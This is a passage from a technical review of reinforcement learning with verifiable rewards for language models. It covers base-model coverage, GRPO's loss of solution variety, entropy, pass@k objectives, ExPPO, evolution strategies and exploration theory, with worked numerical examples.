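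This second result shows that poor coverage must hurt on some task, but not necessarily on every task, because a base model that rarely writes the target's solutions may have correct solutions of its own. This can't happen when the target is the base model restricted to correct responses, because the profile then depends directly on the success rates.

### Why the link to GRPO is weaker

Best-of-N always samples from the same model, but each GRPO update changes the model being sampled, so good coverage at the start does not guarantee good coverage later. Chen and colleagues cite experimental evidence that reinforcement learning often fails without coverage, but they note that its minimal requirements are unknown. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained models on a single AIME problem. A model first fine-tuned on the correct derivation reached about 85% accuracy, while one without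 this fine-tuning stalled near 10%.

A theorem by Huang and colleagues shows that training can be very slow even when the base model has good coverage. They analyse REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds, in a problem with a single prompt. The base model has C ≤ 6, so it finds the best response in at most six attempts on average. The number of updates needed to get within ε of the best reward still grows exponentially in 1/√ε, because the probability of the best response first shrinks to an exponentially small value, even though the expected reward rises throughout. This happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent it.

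Training can make the best response less likely when another response is almost as good and much more common. In a small example, response A has probability 0.2 and reward 1, B has probability 0.7 and reward 0.95, and C has probability 0.1 and reward 0, so the average reward is 0.865. In a softmax model with a separate score for each response, the gradient changes each score in proportion to the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward. These changes are +0.027 for A, +0.060 for B and −0.087 for C. A response becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average of the three changes, which is 0.038. A's score rises by less than that, so A becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward.

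The example works only if the reward can take more than two values. With a single prompt and a binary verifier, the expected reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. But with many prompts, average accuracy can rise while the model loses the ability to solve a particular problem, as in Yang's experiments.

Huang and colleagues prove that resetting the reference model can prevent the collapse. Their scheme repeatedly trains the model against a KL penalty towards its own latest version, much as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps. With penalty weight β and T resets, the final reward is within

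β · ln(2C) / T

of the best possible. On most problems, the model also keeps at least half of the base model's probability of an optimal response throughout training. If C = 100, β = 1 and T = 100, the gap is 0.053 and "most" means at least 79% of problems.

The theorem requires each round of training to come very close to the exact solution of its KL-regularised objective, with a permitted KL divergence of about 3 · 10⁻⁹ in this example. Many implementations take only one to four gradient steps per round. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, the researchers prove that the number of samples grows in proportion to C and to 1/ε³. The complete guarantees, which also count gradient steps, apply only to models that learn a linear function of fixed features. These results show that good initial coverage can be enough for policy-gradient training, but they don't show that it is enough for standard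 GRPO on a full network. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on computation that depends on coverage, so deliberate exploration doesn't remove the need for it.

### How pretraining supplies coverage

Pretraining doesn't use the verifier, so the model can only learn to cover correct responses from the training text. Chen and colleagues model this text as prompts and responses drawn from a data distribution π_D. If a tenth of the responses to each problem in π_D are correct, a model that covers the data well also covers the correct responses well. Suppose a share ε of the data's responses are at least N/10 times less likely under the model than under π_D. Then at most a share 10ε of the correct responses are more than N times less likely under the model than they are among correct responses in π_D. We still need to explain why next-token prediction produces a model that covers the data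 well.

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log π₀(y | x) over the data. Cross-entropy differs from the divergence KL(π_D ‖ π₀) only by a term that does not depend on the model. If W now stands for π_D/π₀, this divergence is the mean of log W, and the coverage profile is the tail probability that log W is at least log N.

A small mean limits the tail. For every N above e (about 2.72),

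Cov_N(π_D ‖ π₀) ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π₀) / ln(N/e).

The proof uses the quantity ln W − 1 + 1/W, which is never negative and has a mean of at most KL under the data distribution. Wherever W is at least N, the quantity is at least ln N − 1, so Markov's inequality gives the bound. If the data distribution is the target policy in the table of three responses, KL is 0.72. At N = 100, the bound is 0.20 and the true value is 0.10.

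The bound is almost tight for some pairs of distributions, but it predicts that long responses need an impractical number of samples. To guarantee a profile of 0.1, it requires N to be about 60,000 when KL is 1 and about 10⁴⁴ when KL is 10. A KL of 10 is realistic because the KL divergence of a response is the sum of its tokens' average contributions, and 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues construct a model class with a single parameter in which any method of choosing a model from n examples can, with probability at least one quarter, end up with a KL of at least H/(4n), where H is the response length.

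Coverage need not worsen as responses get longer, even when KL does. Suppose a model matches the data perfectly on 99% of prompts, and on the other 1% gives every token half the probability it has in the data. For responses of H tokens, KL is then 0.01 · H · ln 2, which is 0.69 for 100 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000. The coverage profile is 1% at both lengths, for every N from 2 up to 2^H, because once a response counts toward the profile, further errors in it increase only KL.

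In the Bernoulli example, which is an extreme case, one prompt has two possible responses, and the rarer one has probability 0.001. A sample of 500 examples has a 61% chance of not containing the rare response. If it doesn't, maximum likelihood, the principle behind next-token prediction, gives that response a probability of zero, which makes KL infinite. Coverage is still excellent, because the model fails on only 0.1% of the data. With a much larger sample, the rare response's estimated probability is very likely to be at least half of its true probability, so no response has a ratio of true to estimated probability above 2. In either case, the coverage profile is at most of order 1/n for a sample of n examples, apart from a factor that depends on the required confidence.

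### Coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy

Chen and colleagues extend this example to general classes of models. Let 𝒩(α) be the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class, in the sense that all log-probabilities agree to within α. Assume realizability, meaning here that the class contains the data distribution. Then, for N ≥ 8 and with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood model satisfies, up to a constant factor,

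Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) · [ln 𝒩(ε)/n + ε] + [ln 𝒩(c · ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n,

where c is a constant and ε can take whatever positive value makes the bound smallest. The first term uses a detailed approximation of the class, but the factor 1/ln N shrinks it as N grows. The second term accounts for rare responses missing from the sample, as in the Bernoulli example. It needs only a coarse approximation, which takes fewer models as N grows. The comparable bound for KL has an additional factor, the logarithm of the worst-case density ratio, which can be proportional to the response length.

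The proof works because logarithmic loss heavily penalizes missing coverage. A model that gives a training example at most 1/N of its true probability loses at least ln N of log-likelihood on it, compared with the true distribution. Suppose a model does this on 1% of the data with N = 1,000. Among 2,000 training examples, there would be about 20 such failures, which would lower the total log-likelihood by about 138. To be the maximum-likelihood choice, the model would have to make up this loss on the other examples. Such large gains are extremely unlikely, because the ratio of the model's probability to the true one, π₀/π_D, averages at most 1 under the data distribution. A model with poor coverage therefore almost always has a lower likelihood than the true distribution, however long the responses are.

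For models that are linear in d fixed features, the theorem gives a profile of about d/n, up to logarithmic factors. When the number of features is unlimited, length can matter again, because the bound depends on the total variation in the features that each next token introduces. This variation stays small if most tokens are easy to predict from the preceding text and a few decide the course of the argument. If every token is uncertain, the variation grows with length, and the number of examples must grow at least as fast.

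Another strong assumption is realizability, which means that the model class contains the exact distribution of human text. No actual model class does. Without realizability, maximum likelihood can select a model that fits common prompts exactly but fails on rare ones, even when the class contains a slightly less accurate model that covers both.

### When a lower loss comes with worse coverage

Chen and colleagues produced this failure in small transformers trained on graphs. Each prompt listed a graph's connections and named a start and an end point, and the model had to write out a path between them. Each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes, with dead ends, and allowed four valid paths. The training data showed one of these paths for each graph. A rule based on odd and even node numbers picked the path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule picked it in the other 10%.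 The prompt revealed which rule applied, but only through a calculation too hard for the model to learn during this stage.

The researchers took a model trained on a broader mixture and fine-tuned it on these graphs for 50,000 steps. KL fell throughout, but the coverage profile improved only until partway through and then worsened. The profile predicted pass@N about as well as KL when N, the number of attempts, was small, and better than KL when N was large.

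Comparing two idealised models shows how this can happen. Neither can tell which rule applies. The first gives each of the two candidate paths a probability of 0.5, and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.1, matching how often each appears in the data.

| | Equal probabilities | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the data | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Coverage profile at N = 5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
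| Pass@5 | 96.9% | 94.1% |

The second model has lower cross-entropy and does much better with a single attempt. The first does better with five attempts because it gives the rarer path a realistic chance of being sampled on every graph. The pass@k curves cross here without any reinforcement learning.

A second experiment tested the effect of path length using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. A small share of the graphs followed rules that the model could not learn from the available data. At the end of training, KL was proportional to path length, while the coverage profile was about the same for all three lengths.

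These results suggest changing either how pretraining updates the model or which checkpoint reinforcement learning starts from. Plain stochastic gradient descent can produce poor coverage on long responses even when maximum likelihood would not. The gradient grows with response length on some prompts, so training needs a small learning rate to stay stable, and the model then learns too slowly on the other prompts. Gradient normalisation limits the size of every step by dividing each batch's gradient g by λ + ‖g‖, where λ is a small constant. Chen and colleagues prove that this removes the explicit dependence on length for linear models. They suspect, but do not prove, that Adam, a common optimiser that rescales gradients similarly, has some of the same benefit.

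Choosing the checkpoint with the best coverage is difficult because computing the coverage profile requires the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. Tournament selection instead compares checkpoints with each other. For each pair, it counts the held-out examples to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the candidate. It then picks the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the idealised example, the equal-probability model gives 10% of the examples 5 times as much probability as the other model does, while the other model never gives an example more than 1.8 times as much. With N = 4, the tournament therefore picks the equal-probability model, whereas cross-entropy would pick the other.

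In the graph experiment, the tournament also found checkpoints with better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL. The tournament's guarantee does not need realizability, but it is loose. With N = 100, for example, one version compares the chosen checkpoint's profile at 1,000 with the best checkpoint's profile at 10 and adds an error term of about 0.1.

### Reinforcement learning from early checkpoints

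If pretraining's contribution is coverage, reinforcement learning should start to work once a model solves enough problems by chance, even if pretraining is far from complete. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early this happens. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved during pretraining.

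When the model had been pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised its pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. A common rule for dividing computation between model size and data recommends about 20 billion tokens for a model of this size. From 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards, GRPO alone did about as well on GSM8K as the usual sequence of fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by GRPO.

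Sampling many rollouts per problem makes a 2% success rate less of an obstacle. The researchers sampled 32, so if every problem had that success rate, 48% of the groups of 32 would contain at least one success. The actual starting rates probably differed, since the 2% was measured on test problems with a prompt that included eight worked examples.

Training from the earliest checkpoints was unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the headline results come from the runs that succeeded. At 4 billion tokens, two runs that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical training rewards, but one succeeded and the other failed. On validation problems, the failed run received little more than the partial reward for correct formatting, and its pass@32 on GSM8K fell. Average coverage at the start therefore does not determine whether a run will improve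 when successes are scarce.

The competition problems in MATH required more preparation. GRPO alone still improved the checkpoints, but throughout pretraining it produced lower accuracy than fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Pretraining a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on the same text raised accuracy both before and after GRPO but did not increase the gain from GRPO. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made that gain much larger, and GRPO alone then matched fine-tuning on worked solutions. At least at this scale, adding relevant text increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than using a larger model did.

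Across checkpoints, a higher pass@k before GRPO generally went with a higher pass@k after it. A higher starting pass@k does not always lead to a larger improvement, because a model that already solves most problems has little left to gain. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds the largest gains when pretraining included a small amount of difficult material. There, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by more than 22 percentage points on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than the difficult problems in pretraining. The gains were modest when pretraining covered difficult material more fully.

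Sampling more rollouts per problem is one way to compensate for poor coverage. Bansal and colleagues compared groups of 5 and 64 rollouts, both on easy problems and on hard ones that the model had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. Both group sizes led to similar final performance. The model learned more from each problem with the larger groups, but needed much less computation with the smaller ones, especially on the hard set. This may be because dividing the same number of rollouts into smaller groups produces more groups that contain a success. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 64 contains a success 96% of the time and a group of 5 only 23% of the time. But 64 rollouts are enough for almost 13 groups of 5, about three of which would contain a success.

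The same study bears on the dispute over sharpening. GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. When it followed fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same problems, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning causes the sharpening. But their tests stop at 32 attempts, and in the earlier experiments base models often needed more than that to overtake the trained models. Yue and colleagues also found that base models overtook models trained directly from them by RLVR, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause.

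## Why does training work without deliberate exploration, and why does variety shrink?

GRPO and closely related methods explore only through random sampling. Theory suggests this is enough when good responses are plentiful. But the same updates favour correct responses the model already produces often, so training tends to narrow the range of solutions.

### When random sampling is enough

In a bandit problem, a simplified model of learning by trial and error, a learner repeatedly chooses among m options, called arms, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. Standard algorithms keep regret low by tracking uncertainty and deliberately trying arms they know little about. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, Overman and Bayati (2026) asked when a learner can do without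 this deliberate exploration.

In their model, arm i pays 1 with probability μ_i and 0 otherwise, and nature draws each μ_i independently from the same distribution. The learner tries every arm once. In each later round t, it picks arm i with probability proportional to

exp(η_t · average reward of arm i so far),

where η_t grows over time, so that the choices gradually concentrate on the arms with the best records. The rule ignores uncertainty, since an average over one trial counts as much as an average over a thousand.

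The main assumption is that good arms are common. For small ε, the share of arms with μ_i of at least 1 − ε must be roughly proportional to ε. If the μ_i are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, about 20 of 2,000 arms succeed at least 99% of the time. Overman and Bayati prove that the expected regret over T rounds is then at most of order

m + T/m,

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term covers the cost of trying every arm, and the second the cost of settling on arms that fall short of perfection by about 1/m. The sum is smallest when m is about √T, and the regret then grows like √T, which is close to the best possible rate.

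The proof shows that, with high probability, many good arms keep high averages throughout. If r arms have averages at least Δ above that of a poor arm, the learner picks that poor arm with probability at most exp(−η_t · Δ)/r. Suppose 90 poor arms have averages 0.3 below those of the good arms, and η_t is 10. The learner then picks a poor arm 82% of the time if there is one good arm, and 31% of the time if there are ten equally good ones.

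When there are few arms, early bad luck can make the only good arm look poor. Overman and Bayati cite an earlier proof that regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In their simulations with 20 arms and 50,000 rounds, the softmax rule had an average regret of 604, against 102 for Thompson sampling, a standard method that tracks uncertainty. With 400 arms and 5,000 rounds, the softmax rule did slightly better than Thompson sampling, with an average regret of 398 against 444.

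The parts of the bandit model correspond loosely to parts of RLVR:

| Bandit | Language model |
|---|---|
| Arm | A way of answering the prompt |
| Reward | The verifier's verdict |
| Many near-perfect arms | A base model that gives correct responses a non-negligible probability |
| Softmax over average rewards | Updates that move probability towards rewarded responses |

Overman and Bayati present this as an analogy, not a theorem about GRPO. A language model cannot try every possible response once, so it depends on the base model to generate promising ones. In a simulated version of this, the learner started with an informative estimate for each arm and skipped the initial trials. Its regret with 2,000 arms over 50,000 rounds fell from roughly 2,000 to 77. Good coverage by the base model therefore replaces much of the exploration that would otherwise be needed.

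The analogy doesn't hold for how credit accumulates. The bandit rule scores each arm by its average reward, so two equally good arms end up with similar probabilities even if the learner has tried one more often than the other. A policy gradient sums the rewards of all sampled responses, so a common response gets more total credit than an equally good rare one.

### How the more common correct response pulls ahead

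Suppose a model has three possible responses to a problem. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while C is wrong and has a probability of 0.6. The average reward J is 0.4. As in the earlier softmax example, an exact policy-gradient step changes each response's score by η · (probability of the response) · (its reward − J), where η is the step size. With η = 1, the changes are +0.18 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.24 for C. The new probabilities are 0.383, 0.113 and 0.504. Both correct responses have become more likely, but A has gone from 3 times as likely as B to 3.38 times as likely, even though they receive the same reward.

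Repeating the update widens the gap further. Let z_A and z_B be the two scores. With very small steps, they grow at rates in the ratio e^(z_A) to e^(z_B), so the quantity

e^(−z_B) − e^(−z_A)

never changes. It starts out positive, because A is more likely than B. This puts a ceiling on z_B, while z_A can grow without limit. Following the path gives:

| Success rate | Probability of A | Probability of B | Odds of A against B |
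|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.300 | 0.100 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.800 | 0.100 | 8 |
| 99% | 0.950 | 0.040 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74 |

B's probability rises at first, while C still has plenty of probability to lose. Later it falls, and in the limit it goes to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes how fast exact updates on a single problem move the probabilities, but not the path they follow.

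The objective does not require this loss of variety, since any split between A and B earns the same reward. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor, so it would keep the odds of A to B at 3. At a success rate of 99%, B would then have a probability of about 0.25 instead of 0.04. In a real network, responses share parameters, so reinforcing one correct solution may also make another more or less likely.

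### What sampling noise adds

Actual training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, derive what one GRPO step does in this softmax model. If a group contains n_A copies of A and n_B copies of B, and each correct rollout has advantage a, the logarithm of the odds of A against B changes by

η · a · (n_A − n_B).

In the example, a group of eight rollouts contains no B 43% of the time. If it contains three A's and five C's, each A has an advantage of 1.29, and a step with η = 0.1 raises the odds of A over B from 3 to 4.4. A group with more B's than A's lowers the odds, but such groups are less common.

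Noise can reduce variety even when the exact gradient is zero. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for planning, which it represents as finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, each node is an arrangement of blocks and each connection is a legal move. The theorem assumes that the model's scores for the next node depend only on the current node and the target, and that the model no longer chooses any wrong node. It measures the loss of variety by the KL divergence from a uniform choice among all valid next nodes to the model's distribution. With a reward of 1 for every correct path and no KL penalty, the expected divergence never falls from one update to the next.

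The result holds because sampling a node raises its score and lowers the others, and when every path is correct, these changes average out to zero. Since the divergence is a convex function of the scores, such changes can only raise it on average. For example, if two valid nodes each have probability 0.5 and η = 1, whichever node the model samples rises to 0.73 and the other falls to 0.27. In either case, the divergence rises from 0 to 0.12.

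Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a one-layer transformer and a random graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% training accuracy, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until it reached one for each pair of start and end points. Accuracy on new pairs fell as variety shrank. A KL penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy.

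This drift after perfect accuracy happens only when the reward has no baseline. Under GRPO, the drift stops once every rollout is correct, because all advantages are then zero. Until then, groups that mix correct and wrong rollouts still produce the uneven updates that Jin and colleagues describe.

### Why Q-learning can keep several solutions

Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow from each possible next step, instead of directly making rewarded steps more likely. Two equally good steps should have the same value, however often the model has tried each. Wang and colleagues use the model's scores as these value estimates. They prove that a possible next node's score converges to 1 if the node is connected to the current node and can lead to the target, 0 if it meets only one of these conditions, and −1 if it meets neither. The rule is slightly different for the target node. All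 valid intermediate steps therefore end up equally likely.

To turn these scores into accurate plans, the model has to sample at a low temperature, which exaggerates differences between scores. If three valid nodes score 1 and 97 others score 0, sampling at the ordinary temperature of 1 would choose a valid node only 8% of the time, compared with 99.9% at a temperature of 0.1.

The guarantee that Q-learning preserves variety in this model also needs more than RLVR normally provides. The reward must penalise every illegal move, whereas an outcome verifier checks only the end result. With an outcome reward alone, all intermediate nodes end up with the same score for a given target, and accuracy in the experiments fell to nearly zero. The theorem also assumes that training keeps trying every possible step, including those that look bad.

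### Entropy as a measure of what remains

Researchers often track the loss of variety by measuring entropy. For a distribution with probabilities p_i, the entropy is −Σ p_i · ln p_i, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. During training, they usually log the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked it in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Without measures to control entropy, validation accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve

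R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

Their explanation starts from how a small update changes the entropy of a softmax distribution:

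change in H ≈ −Cov(log π, change in score),

where the covariance is over the tokens that the model might choose next. Entropy falls when the scores of already likely tokens rise the most. For a simple policy gradient, the change in a token's score is proportional to its probability times its advantage. Reinforcing a likely token therefore lowers entropy, whereas reinforcing a rare one raises it.

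The formula also works for the three responses above. In the first step, the most likely response is wrong, so its score falls. The covariance is −0.08, and entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Once the model succeeds 90% of the time, the covariance is positive and further training lowers entropy. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive in their experiments, so entropy kept falling.

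They proposed two remedies that both restrict updates on a few tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov drops the gradients of some of these tokens, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to those with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe* (2025), the page on these methods in the documentation for the training library verl, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

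Later studies report different results on how well covariance predicts changes in entropy, but they tested different covariances. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds only weak correlations between changes in entropy and the covariance of log-probability with advantage. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) uses the actual changes in the scores instead of advantages, and its covariance formula predicted the direction of entropy change in 95.5% of the intervals between checkpoints, excluding a failed run. The two results are compatible because predicting score changes from advantages requires an assumption about the optimiser, and the first paper suggests that this assumption does not hold in practice.

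Even an accurate account of entropy would leave open which kind of variety the model is losing. For a binary verifier and a success rate p, the entropy of complete responses splits exactly into three parts:

H = h(p) + p · H(correct responses) + (1 − p) · H(wrong responses),

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. Jin and colleagues give an example with two correct and two wrong responses. One model gives the correct responses probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01 and each wrong response 0.25. Another model swaps the two pairs. Both have the same entropy and a success rate of 50%, but only the second regularly finds both correct responses.

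Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using one run of each. Entropy did not predict which method was the most accurate. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of MATH500. In all 12 trained models, token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones, so much of the variety that token entropy measures is variety among failures. Where the researchers could measure the range of distinct correct strategies, it had shrunk to some extent in every trained model. In the 7-billion-parameter run of Clip-Cov, one of the six methods, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% and stayed near zero.

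Cui and colleagues caution that entropy follows different patterns with other models and training data. Their curve describes a regular trade-off under particular conditions. A fall in entropy does not by itself mean that a model has lost useful solutions.

### Rewarding a group of attempts

If a user will sample k responses and keep a correct one, training could aim at pass@k directly. For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chain rule gives

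∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

The factor in front is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, multiplied by k because any of the k attempts could be the only one that succeeds. With k = 8, it is 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 3.8 at 10% and 0.06 at 50%. Compared with ordinary training, training on pass@8 gives more weight to problems with success rates below about 26% and less to the rest.

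A larger weight doesn't create successes where sampling finds none. On a single problem, the factor leaves the direction of the exact gradient unchanged, so A would still gain on B along the path in the table. But the factor makes updates shrink sooner. At a success rate of 90%, it is below one millionth, so training would almost stop while B still had a probability of about 0.1.

To keep several solutions, training needs an objective that counts them separately. Jin and colleagues consider the expected number of different correct solutions among K responses. To first order, raising the probability p_m of solution m increases this number by K(1 − p_m)^(K−1) per unit of added probability. With K = 8, this is 0.66 for A and 3.83 for B in the original example, so the rarer solution receives more credit per response.

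For graded rewards, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) show in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* that the best strategy may depend on the results of earlier attempts. Suppose a safe method earns 0.5 with probability 0.9, a risky method earns 1 with probability 0.25, and each earns nothing otherwise. With two attempts, using each method once gives an expected maximum of 0.588. Starting with the safe method, then switching to the risky one if the first attempt succeeds and repeating the safe one if it fails, gives 0.608.

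In some problems, adapting to earlier attempts improves the result by a factor approaching 1.24 as the number of attempts k grows, even over a strategy that plans each attempt separately in advance. Besides the current state, the learner only has to track the best reward from earlier attempts and the reward so far in the current one. Finding the exact best strategy is NP-hard even when the environment is fully known, but an efficient algorithm can come close.

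Learning for max@k also takes more data. With S states, A actions and attempts of H steps, Poiani and colleagues prove that getting within ε of the best strategy requires on the order of

k · S · A · H³ / ε²

samples, apart from a factor for the required confidence. This is k times the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning. A rare high reward matters more when there are many attempts, so the learner must estimate its probability more precisely. These results assume a small set of states that the learner can sample at will, which is far from the setting of a language model.

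When the verifier is binary and the environment is fully known, adapting has no benefit, because repeating the strategy with the highest success rate is already optimal. Variety helps a language model because the model cannot reliably predict which approach will solve a new problem.

### Two attempts to preserve coverage

Jin and colleagues' method, ExPPO, changes how GRPO divides credit within a group of responses. It measures how surprising each response is by its average −log probability per token, and compares this with the rest of the group. When few responses are correct, ExPPO mainly gives extra credit to unusual correct responses and reduces the penalty for unusual mistakes. When most are correct, it mainly reduces the credit for common correct responses and increases the penalty for common mistakes. No advantage changes sign, so a wrong response never gets positive credit for being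 unusual.

Jin and colleagues measured the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved within 4 to 16 attempts, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The base model scored 44.9%. It scored 38.1% after training with GRPO, 46.1% with ExPPO, and 43.5% and 43.7% with two other recent methods. The ExPPO average varied by about two points between repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so its 1.2-point lead over the base model is uncertain.

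A test with many valid answers measured variety more directly. The model had to choose numbers of coins that added up to a given total. In 128 attempts per problem, the GRPO model found an average of 1.75 different correct answers and the ExPPO model found 4.17. This gap is partly due to accuracy, which was 6% for GRPO and 34% for ExPPO. But ExPPO's correct answers were also more varied. On problems that both models solved at least twice, two correct answers differed 34% of the time under GRPO and 51% under ExPPO.

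Evolution strategies make random changes to the model's weights instead of relying only on random responses. At each step, the algorithm creates a set of slightly altered models, measures the reward of each, and moves the weights towards the alterations that did well:

new weights = old weights + α · average of (standardised reward × random change),

where α sets the step size. The method needs no gradients.

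In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, evolution strategies typically caught up with reinforcement learning at about two attempts per problem and did better with more attempts. Their pass@k stayed above the base model's at every k tested, up to 128, whereas some models trained by reinforcement learning fell below it.

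Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with equal amounts of computation. After training on GSM8K, models trained with GRPO scored below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies improved average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, but GRPO improved pass@1 more. Because the methods reached different levels of pass@1, this comparison can't be used to measure how much variety each one loses for the same gain in accuracy.

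Part of the theoretical explanation is that a varied set of models finds more solutions than copies of an average one. If two models solve a problem with probabilities of 0.4 and 0, one attempt from each succeeds 40% of the time, while two attempts from a model with a success rate of 0.2 succeed 36% of the time. But training ends with a single model, so the update must preserve this benefit. Ba and colleagues prove that it does if the updated model's success rates stay close enough to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the altered models. The condition is strict, requiring an average KL divergence below about 0.000005 between the two sets of success rates when the mixture improves pass@32 by five percentage points.

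Neither method tracks which ideas the model has already tried during training. ExPPO redistributes credit among the responses in the current group, and evolution strategies make random changes. Deliberate exploration would track this, for example by comparing the model's hidden states.

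## What can deliberate exploration gain, and at what computational cost?

Foster and colleagues prove that deliberate exploration can keep the number of verifications low even when the base model rarely produces good responses. But in the worst case, every algorithm must generate many responses to find a good one.

### Reward queries and sampling queries

In their framework, a learning algorithm can make two kinds of query. A reward query submits a response to the verifier and returns the reward. A sampling query returns a response drawn from a model, along with the response's features φ(x, y), a list of d numbers that describes it. In a language model, the features could be the hidden state, the vector of activations that the network computes at a token. The algorithm learns a response's features only by sampling that response, so it can't search through all possible responses for a promising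 one.

An algorithm's data cost is the number of reward queries it needs to bring the KL-regularised objective J_β within ε of its maximum with probability at least 1 − δ. Its computational cost is the number of sampling queries it needs to do the same. This number is only a lower bound on running time, because the algorithm may also do other computation.

The framework defines a weak sampling oracle, which lets an algorithm sample only from the base model, and a strong one, which lets it sample from any model in the class under consideration. Foster and colleagues' algorithms need only the weak oracle, while their lower bounds apply even to algorithms that have the strong one.

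### Models with d adjustable weights

Most of the results concern linear softmax policies, which have the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β).

Here θ is a list of d weights, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ = θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_dφ_d. Setting every weight to zero gives the base model. Training changes only θ and leaves the features φ fixed, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a network, whereas ordinary RLVR trains earlier layers too.

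The formula has the same form as the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, with ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ in place of the verifier's reward. If the expected reward is linear in the features, the best policy therefore belongs to the class, and realizability holds.

Suppose the only feature is 1 for a counting argument and 0 for anything else. The base model uses a counting argument 1% of the time, and counting arguments earn 0.5 more reward on average. At β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies their odds by e^2.5, or about 12, and so uses them 11% of the time. All problems share the same θ, so the algorithm has only one number to estimate, however many problems and responses there are. The amount of data it needs can therefore depend on the number of features instead of on coverage.

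### Online DPO and XPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) originally learned from human comparisons between pairs of responses. Foster and colleagues use an online version that learns from rewards. In each round, the algorithm samples two responses from the current model, verifies both, and chooses a new θ so that

⟨θ, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)⟩

matches the observed difference in reward as closely as possible over all pairs so far. This is ordinary least-squares regression, which computers solve quickly.

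Online DPO explores only passively. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, even with a small number of features, its data cost can be at least of order

min{C, exp(R/β)}.

C is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response, and R is the largest possible reward. The best policy cannot raise a probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β), so this second term is also an upper bound on C.

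XPO, the algorithm with an exploration bonus that appeared in the theory of sharpening, adds one term to the quantity that online DPO minimises:

α · (sum of log π_θ(y₂) over earlier rounds),

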